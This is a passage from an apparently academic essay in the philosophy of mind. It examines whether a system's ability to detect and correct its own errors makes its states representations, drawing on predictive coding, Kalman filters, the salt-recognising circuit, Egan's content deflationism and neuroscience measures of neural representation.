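To calculate the error, the brain only has to compare the quacking it predicts with the sounds that arrive. It doesn't already have to know that DUCK means *duck*. The states that respond to quacking and feathers have simpler contents, which Buckner thinks they got from evolution or from basic forms of learning such as those Dretske described. The system's present organisation and surroundings determine which way corrections will tend to go, much as the slope of a hillside determines where a ball will come to rest, so the future doesn't have to act on the present.

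Buckner's model for this process is a network that Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers proposed as an account of the hippocampus. The network learns to predict its own next input. Because its middle layer has fewer units than its input, it can't memorise every pattern, and has to group patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. The features of ducks, like those of most natural kinds, reliably occur together, so a network that keeps reducing its errors will tend to form groups that match such kinds.

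The theory could also help with disputes in animal psychology. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues from 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking animal preferred food behind a barrier, where the dominant animal could not see it. Some psychologists say it represented what its rival could see, while others say it represented only its rival's line of gaze, a line from the eyes to the nearest solid object. Both sides accept the data, and dozens of further experiments have not settled the dispute. On Buckner's theory, we should look at how the chimpanzee corrects its mistakes. Suppose the dominant animal faces the food but the light is too dim for it to see. If a low-ranking chimpanzee gradually learned to take food in such cases, and adjusted to other conditions that affect sight, its state would be on the way to indicating seeing.

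A drawback of Buckner's theory is that it cannot count something as an error if no correction would ever reveal it. If every decoy at a pond had real feathers and a hidden loudspeaker, and nobody ever got close enough to find out, no prediction would fail, so no correction would separate the decoys from the ducks. By Buckner's definition, DUCK would then mean *duck or decoy* for someone who learned it at that pond, and applying it to a decoy would never be an error. Mendelovici raised the possibility that objects have no colours and that colour experience is always wrong in the same way. Buckner's theory could not count this as an error either if no correction would ever reveal it. His account lets content go beyond what a system can tell apart now, but only as far as its corrections would lead it to tell things apart.

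### What a failure shows

When the child's hand closes on nothing, the child learns that something is wrong, but not what. The block may be a picture, or a real block too far away. Bickhard himself says that a failed interaction shows only that at least one of its presuppositions was false. Gładziejewski's car always registers bumps as errors in the groove, although a loose rudder would cause the same bumps.

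A system can fail even when all its representations are accurate. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. She fails to reach the university because her belief is false. If the service were still running and a meteor hit the bus, she would also fail, but her belief that the bus normally comes at 9:05 would be true. Success does not show that representations are accurate either, since two mistakes can cancel out. A driver who misremembers both which turning to take and which side of the road the shop is on may still reach it.

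A system can narrow down the source of an error if it has more evidence. When two gauges disagree, either could be broken, but a third will usually agree with one of them. The child can look at the rug from another angle, which tests the block separately from the reach. Learning can also succeed without identifying the source of each error. In Buckner's model, the network spreads each correction over many connections and, over time, tends to keep the changes that reduce its errors. These replies explain how a system can improve, but they don't fully explain how detecting errors could make a particular state a representation. In a simple system, a failure shows only that something is wrong in the whole arrangement of states and movements. Only a system with several partly independent ways to check can attribute the error to one state.

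Checking states against one another can miss errors, because the states can all agree and all be false. If one faulty cable feeds both speed gauges, both will show the same wrong speed. Making states agree can even produce the error. In the McGurk effect, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" often hear "da", which was neither spoken nor mouthed. Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?*, a commentary in Polish on a book by Bielecka, considers models of perception, movement, memory and self-justification in which a drive for coherence regularly leads to false representations. He argues that coherence is still a guide to truth, other things being equal. That is enough for Bielecka and Miłkowski, who need incoherence to be a usable sign of error but not an infallible one. Still, coherence helps only a system that keeps taking in new information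 from sources that can disagree.

### Detecting an error without representing it

To detect that a representation is wrong, a system may have to represent that it is wrong. As Gładziejewski reconstructs it, Bickhard's objection to correspondence theories is that this leads to an infinite regress. To check a representation R₁, the system needs a second representation, R₂, of whether R₁ corresponds to the world. But R₂ may be wrong too, so the system needs R₃ to check R₂, and so on. The problem is worse for anyone who makes error detection a condition for representation, because R₁ would not be a representation at all until R₂ was one.

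Defenders of the condition all give much the same reply, that detecting an error does not require representing it. For Bickhard, the system either enters the indicated internal state or fails to. Gładziejewski says that a reliable indicator of failure is enough, even if it represents nothing, as long as the mechanism reacts to it. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* describes checking for coherence as a purely computational process that does not presuppose that anything has meaning. A comparator can subtract 100 from 140 without representing that the numbers are about an engine.

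This stops the regress. It also confirms that correspondence theories can have error detection, since a comparator works the same way whatever gives the states their content. But Ramsey could object that the comparator's signal is one more causal relay. The reply must be that the signal need not represent anything. It matters because it affects another state, which the system keeps while that state works and changes when it doesn't. Bielecka and Miłkowski add that not every discrepancy counts as a representational error, and the Watt governor shows why. The governor reacts to the difference between the actual and desired speeds by changing the engine, whereas a system that detects a representational error reacts to a sign that its own state is inaccurate and can change that state.

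### Frogs and Macbeth

Fodor compares a frog with Macbeth in a passage that Bielecka and Miłkowski quote. Macbeth is sometimes startled by a dagger that isn't there, but he can discover his mistake and recover. Fodor thinks frogs cannot tell flies from pellets at all. If a state is a representation only when the system can detect its errors, Macbeth's state qualifies and the frog's seems not to, although scientists have long treated the frog cells that respond to flies as a standard example of representation.

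Gładziejewski is prepared to accept a restrictive result in order to meet Ramsey's challenge, though he does not mean his four conditions as a definition. Buckner attributes forward-looking content only to flexible learners and grants frogs the simpler kind that evolution provides. Bickhard can say that the frog detects some errors, since a snap that leaves its mouth empty has not gone as indicated. The number of animals that the requirement excludes therefore depends partly on which contents we attribute to them. For example, a frog can discover its error if it represents the chance to catch something, but perhaps not if it represents food and swallows an inedible pellet.

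A state can probably also be wrong without the system being able to detect the error. Suppose an injury leaves a man able to remember that his train goes at noon, but unable to correct the memory when it proves false. He keeps arriving at noon for a train that now leaves at eleven. It would be odd to say that the injury stopped the memory from being about the train, since its being false still explains why he misses it. Facchin made a similar point about the alarm, whose capacitor works the same way with or without the added parts that detect errors.

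Bickhard would answer that the man's memory is now false only for an observer. But "false for the system" can mean that the error harms the system or that the system registers it, and on his own theory the first can happen without the second. A bacterium might meet a chemical that triggers its sugar receptors but provides no energy. Swimming towards the chemical presupposes that doing so will help keep the bacterium alive, which is false. Yet the bacterium swims exactly as it would towards sugar, so nothing in it registers a failure before it starves. The presupposition is false because the swimming does no good, whether or not the bacterium ever detects this.

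This bacterium learns nothing, so the example does not affect Bickhard's argument from learning. A system that learns from its mistakes must be able to detect some of them, and an error in one of its states can lead to that state's correction. This gives the state a role that Ramsey's firing pin lacks, which is a strong reason to call the state a representation, but not a reason to deny that the injured man's memory is one.

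## How an expectation is checked against input

A system can detect an error in one of its own states only if that state leads to a prediction and a failed prediction changes the state. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) describe a small neural circuit that works this way and simulate it on a computer.

They begin with an argument much like Ramsey's about the firing pin. We gain nothing by saying that the second domino in a falling row represents the first. They conclude that a state can represent something only if it can occur when that thing is absent, and so can be wrong. Like Bickhard, they think that the standard for being wrong must lie inside the system. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake can discover the mistake because they expect a snake to have scales and be able to bite, and the rope has no scales and can't bite.

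### A circuit that recognises salt

You never observe all of salt's properties at once. You see that it is white when you look at it, notice that it is salty when you taste it, and get thirsty when you eat too much of it. In the model, a concept is a set of patterns, and each pattern is a group of elements that should occur together if the concept applies. The simplified concept of salt has two patterns, *looking and white* and *tasting and salty*. A pattern becomes applicable when half its elements are present and complete when all of them are.

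The circuit should accept "salt" when at least one pattern applies, every pattern that applies is complete, and nothing unexpected is present. Otherwise it should reject or drop "salt".

| What happens | *Looking and white* | *Tasting and salty* | "Salt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees white grains | Complete | Not applicable | Accepted |
| The person tastes them, and they are salty | Complete | Complete | Kept |
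| The person tastes them, and they are not salty | Complete | Applicable but incomplete | Dropped |

The circuit has a unit for each element and, above these, a concept unit for "salt" and another for "sugar". Each element also has two error units, one that signals when the element is expected but missing and one that signals when it is present but not expected. If "salt" is active but the person tastes no saltiness in the grains, the error unit for missing saltiness becomes active. All the error units together inhibit the concept units, so "salt" switches off. The concept units also inhibit each other, so they compete to explain the input. Each also excites itself and can stay active without continued input.

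No system could store a list of everything that salt doesn't do, such as catch fire or grow mould, so Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that any input no active concept accounts for should count as evidence against the current concept. If a dog barks while you taste the grains, the bark doesn't count against "salt" as long as an active concept of a dog accounts for it. An unexplained bark would count against "salt" as much as a wrong taste would, because the circuit adds up all its errors before inhibiting the concepts.

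A system passes what we can call the expectation test if it uses a state to predict further input and revises the state when the input doesn't match the prediction. The circuit passes this test. Whiteness is enough to activate "salt", which then leads to a prediction about taste. The system doesn't have to catch every mistake to pass. If a salt substitute looked and tasted exactly like salt, this circuit would never drop "salt", just as Buckner's learner would never correct DUCK at a pond full of perfect decoys.

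Linking facts through a concept also takes fewer connections. Connecting ten facts about salt directly to one another would take about a hundred connections, counting both directions, while connecting each one to and from a single "salt" unit takes twenty. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya therefore expect efficient systems to infer hidden things like salt, whether or not philosophers require it.

### Painted wrinkles and coloured balls

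In a feedforward network, signals pass in one direction, from input to output. Researchers often say that such networks represent hidden properties, such as the age of a face. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suppose that one has learned to recognise old faces by their wrinkles and longer ear lobes. When someone paints wrinkles on a young face, the network classifies it as old. An observer would call this a mistake about age, but the network is responding to wrinkles, which are visible. It makes no further prediction from its output "old", such as how the face will look after a wash, so no later input can contradict it.

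This shows that the network can't detect the error. To conclude that there is no error, we would also have to accept Bickhard's requirement. On Shea's theory, training could give the output the function of tracking age, and the output for the painted face would then be false.

One of the networks they discuss, a variational autoencoder, is a less simple case than the argument suggests. It compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image, and training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. But in ordinary use after training, the network doesn't use that difference to change its code for a particular face, so it still fails the test even though its training involved a comparison.

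Bayesian inference revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well that hypothesis predicts the data, but Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that we can apply it to an agent that has nothing to be wrong about. They describe a toy world with one red ball and one green ball, where an agent can only look at one of them and infer whether it is ball A, the red one, or ball B, the green one. We can apply Bayes' theorem to this task, but "ball A" is just a label for the redness that the agent already sees and doesn't refer to anything hidden.

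A small change to the example makes error detection possible. Suppose the agent's eye reports the right colour only 90% of the time, and the same ball stays in front of it. If both balls were equally likely at first, one report of red raises the probability of ball A to 0.9. The agent should then expect another report of red with probability 0.82. If the second report is green, the probability of ball A falls to 0.5, and if the third is green too, it falls to 0.1. The agent uses Bayes' theorem in both versions, but "ball A" predicts something about the next look only in the second. So Bayesian inference alone is not enough to pass the test, but a Bayesian system can pass if its hypotheses predict further input. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya accept that many Bayesian models have such hypotheses.

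### Predictive coding with one number

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input using a generative model, an internal model of how things in the world produce sensory signals. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the prediction errors. The higher levels then change their estimates to reduce these errors.

Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, explains the calculation with a simple animal that estimates the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The animal has a prior expectation about size, which it learned from earlier food, and one noisy reading of the light. In the simplest case, where the predicted light equals the estimated size φ, the estimate changes at the rate

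(prior mean − φ) / prior variance + (input − φ) / input variance.

Suppose that the prior mean is 0, the input is 2 and both variances are 1. The rate is then (0 − φ) + (2 − φ), or 2 − 2φ. An estimate that starts at 0 rises, more and more slowly, and settles at 1, where the rate is zero. It is then 1 above the prior mean and 1 below the input, so two errors of size 1 remain. The sum of the squared errors has fallen from 4 to 2, the smallest possible value. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) derives a general form in which the brain divides each squared error by its variance, so more reliable signals count for more. If the variance of the input were 1/4, the estimate would settle at 1.6.

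Reducing such a quantity may not amount to finding a state wrong, because neither the presence nor the absence of error shows whether the estimate is true. If the food's size really is 1, the estimate is exactly right despite the remaining errors, and the light was misleadingly bright. If the food's size is 2 but a shadow reduces the reading to 0, the estimate stays at 0 with no error.

It is also doubtful that the move from 0 to 1 is a correction. With these settings, the final estimate is always half the input, so a device that halved its input would give the same answer without predicting or comparing anything. The repeated adjustments are one way to calculate a compromise between the prior and a single reading. They become a test of the estimate when the animal keeps it and takes another reading. If the animal has settled on 1 and the next reading is 5, the new error leads it to revise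 that estimate.

*Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* gives an even simpler rule: the estimate changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted input. With a steady input of 2 and no prior to hold it back, the estimate would move to 2 and the error would disappear, leaving the estimate as just a delayed copy of the input.

Some networks that engineers call "predictive coding networks" don't predict their input. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes networks in which each layer predicts the activity of the next, from the input towards the output. During training, the network also compares its output with a correct answer from the data, and changes the activity of its inner layers to reduce all the errors together. If the trained network then receives an image without the answer, and each inner layer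 starts with the activity that the layer before it predicts, all the errors are zero and nothing changes. Used this way, the network is an ordinary feedforward classifier, and it could classify the face with painted wrinkles as old without revising its answer.

### Is predictive coding a theory of representations?

Philosophers disagree about whether the states that predictive coding posits are representations. Dolega's *Moderate Predictive Processing* describes two camps. Conservatives think the theory explains cognition by positing genuine representations, while radicals think some parts of the machinery are not representations.

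Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, defends the conservative view by comparing the generative model to a map. The model is supposed to resemble the world in three ways:

- Each hidden cause in the model predicts certain sensory signals, as a tiger tends to produce the sight of stripes and the sound of roaring.
- The causes in the model affect one another as the corresponding things in the world do.
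- The model gives more weight to common things than to rare ones.

The model also guides action and predicts input before it arrives. It may work without input during imagery and dreams, though Gładziejewski treats this as more speculative.

The model meets the error-detection condition through its prediction errors. If someone mistakes a live tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it, what happens next will differ greatly from what the "toy" hypothesis predicts. Once the error is large enough, the brain looks for a better hypothesis.

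Two faults could have caused this mistake. The person's model might not distinguish tigers from toys, like a map that leaves out a street. Or the model might be good, but poor light leads the person to apply the wrong part of it, like a tourist in Brooklyn who has an accurate map of New York but thinks he is in Upper Manhattan. We can't tell which fault occurred from the mistake alone. Gładziejewski points out that, in predictive coding, the brain can respond by changing either its current hypothesis or the model itself. He accepts that prediction error is only a fallible sign of misrepresentation, since the brain might miscalculate the error. A false hypothesis can also predict well for a while.

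In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin disputes the claim that the generative model resembles the world. Gładziejewski argues that the model is a kind of graph (a set of points joined by lines) whose pattern matches the pattern of causes in the world. Facchin objects that a graph is a mathematical object, whereas a representational vehicle has to be physical. Supporting the claim of resemblance would require finding the matching pattern in the brain or in an artificial network.

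In artificial networks, the connections store much of the model, and each connection usually helps with many things. The definition of structural resemblance requires a connection to correspond to one thing in the world, but a connection that helps a network recognise tigers may also help it recognise zebras. If we allowed it to correspond to both, its content would be *tiger or zebra*, and the disjunction problem would return. Facchin also considers treating the whole brain as one large model of the world, but this model could never work while decoupled from the world, because the brain is always in causal contact with it.

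These objections show that Gładziejewski's argument for a match is incomplete, but they don't rule out a match. They also don't affect error detection, because a system can predict an input, register a difference and revise its state whether or not that state resembles anything. Predictive coding could therefore pass the expectation test even if Facchin is right about structure.

Facchin, in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, raises a different objection, using Bovet's robot network. The network has two groups of units for each sense and for the motors, one for the current reading and one for the predicted reading. It subtracts one reading from the other and sends the error to the prediction units for the other senses. By moving around, the robot learns how its movements change its readings.

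Bovet tested a version modelled on crickets. When a female cricket turns towards a male's song, the scene slides across her eyes, which tends to trigger a reflex that reverses the turn. Crickets seem to predict this visual change and suppress the reflex. Bovet's robot steered towards a light, which stood in for the song, while noise in the motor units made it swerve. With the connection between its vision and motor units removed, the robot couldn't predict how each swerve would change its view. The reflex kept turning it off course, and it often failed to reach the light. With the connection restored, it moved smoothly to the light.

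The network predicts, compares and revises, but Facchin denies that it represents anything. Conservatives say that a representation must be about something definite in the world, such as the light source. This network learns only about the states of the robot's own sensors and motors, and Bovet assigned it no function beyond these. Facchin adds that a state whose content is only its nearest cause could never be wrong.

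That last point is correct about a state that only registers the current sensor reading, but not about a prediction. When the network predicts that the camera image will slide to the left, the slide hasn't happened yet and may not happen, so the prediction can be false even if it concerns only the camera. Facchin's argument does show that passing the expectation test doesn't settle whether a state represents something out in the world or only the sensor's input. The network can detect an error in its prediction of the next camera image without having any state that is about a light source.

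### Expectations and goals

In the cricket experiment, Bovet started the robot moving by raising its predicted battery level above the actual one. During training, the battery level had gone up whenever the robot reached the light, so the robot reduced the error by driving there. The "prediction" of a fuller battery worked as a goal, so the error did not mean that the robot was mistaken about its battery.

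According to predictive coding, the brain produces every action by predicting the sensations that the movement would cause, and the body moves until they occur. Gładziejewski's example is a person who sees a tiger, adopts the false hypothesis of being somewhere safe, and makes it true by running away. Similarly, a cross on a map can mean "I am here" or "I need to go there". If I am not at the cross, I should move the cross in the first case and myself in the second.

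When a thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 17, it turns on the heating to warm the room. It doesn't change its setting, which was never an estimate of the room's temperature, or check whether the reading is correct. If the room is really at 20 and the thermometer is faulty, the thermostat turns on the heating just the same. It therefore fails the expectation test, although it compares two quantities and acts on the difference.

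One could still describe the thermostat as predicting 20 degrees and acting to make that true. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the Watt governor this way. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts that such a description is possible, but distinguishes being a model from having one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings, but the governor doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences. The commentary suggests that we have reason to say a system has a model when this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. Calling the thermostat's setting a prediction doesn't seem to tell us anything new about what the thermostat will do.

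The same kind of error signal can serve an expectation or a goal, and to tell which, we have to look at what the error changes. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya imagine someone who wants to cure meat but has no salt. The error unit for a missing element becomes active, and the person goes to fetch salt. In the earlier example, when the grains didn't taste salty, the same kind of signal switched off "salt".

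### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is a method that engineers use to track something that changes, such as the position of an aircraft, from noisy readings. Suppose that a cart's filter estimates its position as 10 metres along a track and assumes a speed of 2 metres a second. It predicts that the cart will be at 12 metres a second later. The position sensor then reads 13. The filter sets its new estimate to

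prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. If they are equal, K is one half and the new estimate is 12.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the predictive coding example, where a prior of 0 and an input of 2 gave 1. This is to be expected, since *Brain in the Dark* (2025) describes predictive coding as a form of Bayesian filtering, a family of methods that includes the Kalman filter. But the cart's prediction comes from an estimate based on earlier readings, and the filter makes it before the new reading arrives.

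Unlike a thermostat, the Kalman filter changes its own estimate, so it passes the expectation test. Gładziejewski relies on this when he applies his four conditions to the philosopher Rick Grush's theory that the brain contains emulators, which are internal simulations of the body and its surroundings. Kalman filtering compares an emulator's predictions with feedback from the senses, and this comparison meets the condition of error detection.

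To tell whether a system checks an expectation against input, we have to find the comparison in its mechanism. Its outputs alone can't show this, and neither can an equation that happens to describe them. For example, two devices can compute the same running average in different ways. After readings of 4 and 6, the first stores the average, 5. If the next reading is 8, it moves a third of the way from 5 to 8 and gets 6. The second stores the total and the number of readings, and divides 18 by 3. The two always give the same answers, but only the first compares a reading with an earlier estimate. The test might look too easy because even a running average seems to pass it, but a device can compute one without making this comparison.

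A basic Kalman filter also detects only some of its errors. Suppose the cart's wheels slip and it moves at 1 metre a second while the filter still assumes 2. If the sensor is accurate and K stays at one half, the filter's prediction ends up 2 metres too far ahead each second, and its corrected estimate 1 metre too far ahead. The filter registers an error each time but never revises the assumption that causes it. In Gładziejewski's terms, it can correct its place on the map but not the map itself. A more elaborate filter could also estimate the speed.

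It seems best to accept that the Kalman filter passes the test. The cart can steer by the filter's estimate when the sensor stops working, and the filter can use a later reading to detect that the estimate was wrong. This is a modest ability, and passing the test does not imply that the filter understands tracks or carts. Someone who wants to reserve "representation" for richer systems would have to require more, such as several independent ways to check a state, or the ability to revise the model as well as the estimate.

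### Conditions for a strict test

A strict version of the expectation test has three conditions.

- **The state leads to a prediction that goes beyond the input that triggered it.** The prediction may concern another sense, a later moment or the result of an action. Reconstructing the triggering input doesn't count, because the system would then be checking the state only against the evidence that produced it.
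- **The system itself compares the prediction with what happens.** A researcher who notices the difference doesn't make the system pass. Nor does a comparison that takes place only during training, which matters for transformers and video models, since developers train many of them to predict data.
- **The system revises the state because the prediction failed.** It isn't enough that the state changes when new input arrives. A mercury thermometer moves from 20 to 17 as a room cools, but this is a response to the cold and not to a failed prediction of 20.

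An experimenter can check the third condition by holding the new input fixed and changing the system's prediction. A reading of 13 raises the cart's estimate if the filter predicted 12, leaves it unchanged if the filter predicted 13, and lowers it if the filter predicted 14. The thermometer, by contrast, settles at 17 degrees in a 17-degree room, whatever it showed before.

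## Whether the word "representation" adds to an explanation

An engineer could explain a Kalman filter entirely in terms of voltages and switches, without saying that it estimates the cart's position. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a test for whether such a system contains representations. The test, as Ward quotes it, is whether there is any "explanatory utility in describing the system in representational terms". If treating some of its parts as representations helps us understand substantially better how the system works, that is the best evidence we could have that it contains them. We have no reason to suppose that it does if treating them this way explains nothing new.

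Van Gelder tests whether calling a state a representation adds to an explanation. He is sceptical that the mind is a computer, but philosophers who think it is one use much the same test, and so does Ramsey. They reach different verdicts, partly because the test doesn't settle how much a purely causal description may include. It also doesn't settle whether a description that is useful to scientists is true of the brain.

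### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan takes this last position in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. She opposes the view that beliefs, concepts and perceptions involve inner representations that stand in a real relation to things outside the mind. Hill (2026) admires the book but rejects its main claims in a review titled *Deflating Mental Representations*. Hill notes that most defenders of the view Egan opposes hope to explain this relation without using semantic concepts. Egan thinks there is no such relation to explain.

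In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe how Egan's account works. Suppose an insect walks 3 metres east from its nest and then 4 metres north. Cells in its brain keep a running total for each direction, and a circuit uses the totals to calculate the distance to the nest. A realization function, as Egan calls it, groups the brain's physical states into computational ones, so that many slightly different patterns of firing count as the same vehicle. An interpretation function then assigns numbers to the vehicles. Here it assigns 3 and 4 to the totals and 5 to the circuit's output, because the circuit computes √(x² + y²). For Egan, both the vehicles and the computation are real. We supply what she calls an intentional gloss only when we add that 3 and 4 are distances in metres and that 5 is the distance to the nest.

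The gloss is useful because it connects the arithmetic with what the scientists wanted to explain, how the insect gets home. It also picks out the causes that matter to them from a long chain, and it can serve as a placeholder for discoveries they haven't made yet. But Egan puts it outside the theory proper, so a computational theory that uses it "incurs no explanatory debt". On a treadmill, the insect's circuit could perform the same computation even though the insect would not have moved away from anything. Egan's view also makes the disjunction problem much less pressing, since a gloss only has to be as precise as the scientists' purposes require.

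Mace and Roskies object that Egan can't keep the vehicles and leave out the content, because scientists need the content to find the vehicles. Experimenters start with a variable, such as a cue or a feature of the stimulus, and look for neural signals that correlate with it. They provisionally treat a signal as representing that variable, then revise. For example, they may decide that the timing of a cell's spikes matters more than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Two bursts of five spikes with different spacing are the same vehicle if the brain uses a rate code, but different vehicles if it uses timing. To find out which code it uses, researchers might check whether rate or timing tracks the animal's location better, which means using the content that Egan places outside the theory.

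Egan could reply that the way we find something need not be part of what it is. Gas companies add a smell to methane so that people notice leaks, but the smell doesn't explain how methane burns. She could also say that the two bursts are the same vehicle if later cells respond to both in the same way, which is a purely causal standard. But later cells will often respond a little differently, and researchers have to decide which differences to ignore, partly by asking which ones affect how the animal finds its way. Experiments may not settle the question either. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, points out that an intervention in the brain changes several variables at once and researchers cannot hold everything else steady.

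Mace and Roskies admit that a finished theory might not need content. They suspect that Egan's position is unstable and will become either pragmatism about both vehicles and content or realism about both. A limited pragmatism about vehicles would do her position little harm, because vehicles can be real even if our purposes help decide where their boundaries lie, just as a mountain is real even though a surveyor's purposes help decide where it ends.

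### What the notion does for scientists

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the notion of representation helps neuroscientists do, and sets aside the question of what representation is. Philosophers usually assume that an explanation in terms of representations works by attributing a special property to part of the brain, so they try to define that property. Richmond points out that a concept can help scientists in other ways.

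Thinking of a system's parts as representations lets people use a structure from elsewhere to describe the causes inside the system. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach might treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, using the structure of logic as a model of the wiring. Researchers describe one part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device full of gears, in terms of the moon's uneven motion. The part is a pin that moves in a slot. Neuroscientists who study how a mouse gets home use the relation between the path it has taken and the shortest way back as a model of what its brain does.

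Richmond also argues that when we call something a misrepresentation, such as seeing a face in an electrical socket, we mark it as a departure from the pattern that the model is mainly meant to capture, much as mineralogists call some crystals imperfect. Scientists can study such cases if they reveal something interesting about the process, and ignore them otherwise. If someone made a fake face that nobody could tell from a real one, Richmond would ask what we can learn from a response to it about the causes of face recognition, whereas philosophers would ask whether the response was false.

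His approach still gives reasons for preferring one content to another. Hippocampal activity correlates with both a mouse's location and the direction it intends to turn. But it correlates with the intended turn only because mice tend to move to one side before turning, so a model based on location is better.

Richmond does not mean this as a theory of what representation is. It would be a bad one, because the hippocampus of one mouse is an excellent model of another's, but neither represents the other. It also matters to Bickhard that a Kalman filter responds to some of its own errors, while a faulty thermometer doesn't. Richmond could include the filter's correction in a causal model, but his account gives no reason to treat the filter's errors as a different kind from the thermometer's.

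If the notion of representation is a tool, scientists may be able to use it before anyone has defined it. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists have to, because a scientific concept is partly defined by the knowledge it is supposed to help produce. Neuroscientists want to explain how nervous systems carry out perception, memory and decision-making, but they don't yet agree on what a successful explanation would look like. So they can't say in advance which neural properties, or which features of the world, will be part of it.

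One of Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's examples is the retina. If you press on your closed eye, you see patches of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these cells represent light and not pressure, since only the response to light has a recognised role in vision. But Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reject using the word "representation" just for social or professional gain, or without aiming to explain a cognitive capacity.

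A reader commenting on the essay asks how scientists will recognise success if they can't specify the goal. The question is fair, but people sometimes recognise a good explanation that they could not have described beforehand. The reader also claims that no amount of correlation could settle what a neural state means. This is probably true, but neuroscientists can also intervene on a state and study how an animal acquired it.

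Ambiguity does more harm when a conclusion depends on it. In a discussion in The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao was happy for neuroscientists to keep using "representation" for states that have little to do with mental representation. She objected only to "equivocating between the two" and pretending to have an explanation. For example, finding cells that respond to faces doesn't explain how someone can think about an absent friend, even if scientists call both the response and the thought representations. The philosopher Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the two uses apart.

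### Four ways to assess a neural response

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by saying exactly what they have measured. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence into four kinds. For example, a monkey might watch dots drift up or down and report the direction by moving its eyes, while researchers record from cells in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the brain that responds to visual motion. Let s be the direction of the dots, r the cells' response, and n some other feature, such as brightness.

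- *Sensitivity* is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the direction that the response removes.
- *Specificity* is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the direction explains.
- *Invariance* is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). For a given direction, the response still varies somewhat, and invariance is the share of this variation that brightness does not explain.
- *Functionality* means that the rest of the brain uses the response. It concerns causes, so no measure of information is enough to establish it.

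The first three range from 0 to 1. Suppose that up and down are equally likely, that half the displays are bright whichever way the dots move, and that the cells have four equally common levels of activity. The two lower levels occur only when the dots move down, and the two higher only when they move up. H(s) is then 1 bit and H(r) is 2 bits. The direction can always be inferred from the response, so the mutual information is 1 bit, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is ½. Each direction leaves two possible levels. If bright dots always produce the higher of the two, brightness explains all the remaining variation and invariance is 0. If the remaining variation is random noise, invariance is 1.

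These results depend on which features the researchers include. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, researchers look for a representation of ripeness using apples that turn red as they ripen. Cells that respond to red will then seem to represent ripeness. If the researchers switch to a variety that can be green when ripe, and compare ripe and unripe apples of the same colour, they will find that the cells carry no information about ripeness. A similar dispute concerns the parietal cortex, where activity varies with the number of items a person sees. Some brain scans suggest that this activity also depends on the size of the items, so it may represent a mixture of number and size.

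Looking for the area with the most information isn't enough. Information about a stimulus can be lost along a chain of causes but never gained, so later visual areas can't carry more information about an object than the retina passes on to them. But their activity is more specific to the kind of object and depends less on details such as its orientation.

Experiments also support MT's functional role in motion perception. In 1990 Salzman and colleagues used small electric currents to stimulate MT cells that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Other researchers found that damage to MT impaired monkeys' perception of motion.

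### One experiment, two descriptions

*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the account, presented these four features as what researchers try to establish when they claim that a neural response represents something. The neuroscientist John Krakauer and William Ramsey replied in *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* that what researchers commonly present as evidence for neural representations isn't evidence for them. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that we would explain and predict just as much by treating the neural states as "causal mediators", or relays. We can describe the experiments on MT in terms of either representations or causal mediators.

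| Finding | As a representation | As a causal relay |
|---|---|---|
| Some cells fire more when the dots move up | The cells represent upward motion | Upward motion excites the cells |
| A current in these cells makes the monkey report "up" more often, even when the dots move down | The current makes the brain misrepresent the direction | The current excites the cells, which make an upward eye movement more likely |
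| Damage to MT makes the reports less accurate | The brain has lost a representation of direction | The damage has broken a link between the dots and the eye movement |

The relay description accounts for every finding in the table. A gun's firing pin, Ramsey's example of a relay, would also do very well on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions. Its movement shows whether someone has pulled the trigger, varies with little else, doesn't depend on who pulled it, and fires the round. Pohl and colleagues could exclude the gun by saying that functionality means making information available to other *cognitive* processes, which a gun doesn't have. This would exclude it only for not being a cognitive system, as Rupert's conditions did.

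Pohl and colleagues say their framework is not meant to settle what a representation is. This makes it a good way to compare studies of a response, but it can't show that a high-scoring response is more than a relay.

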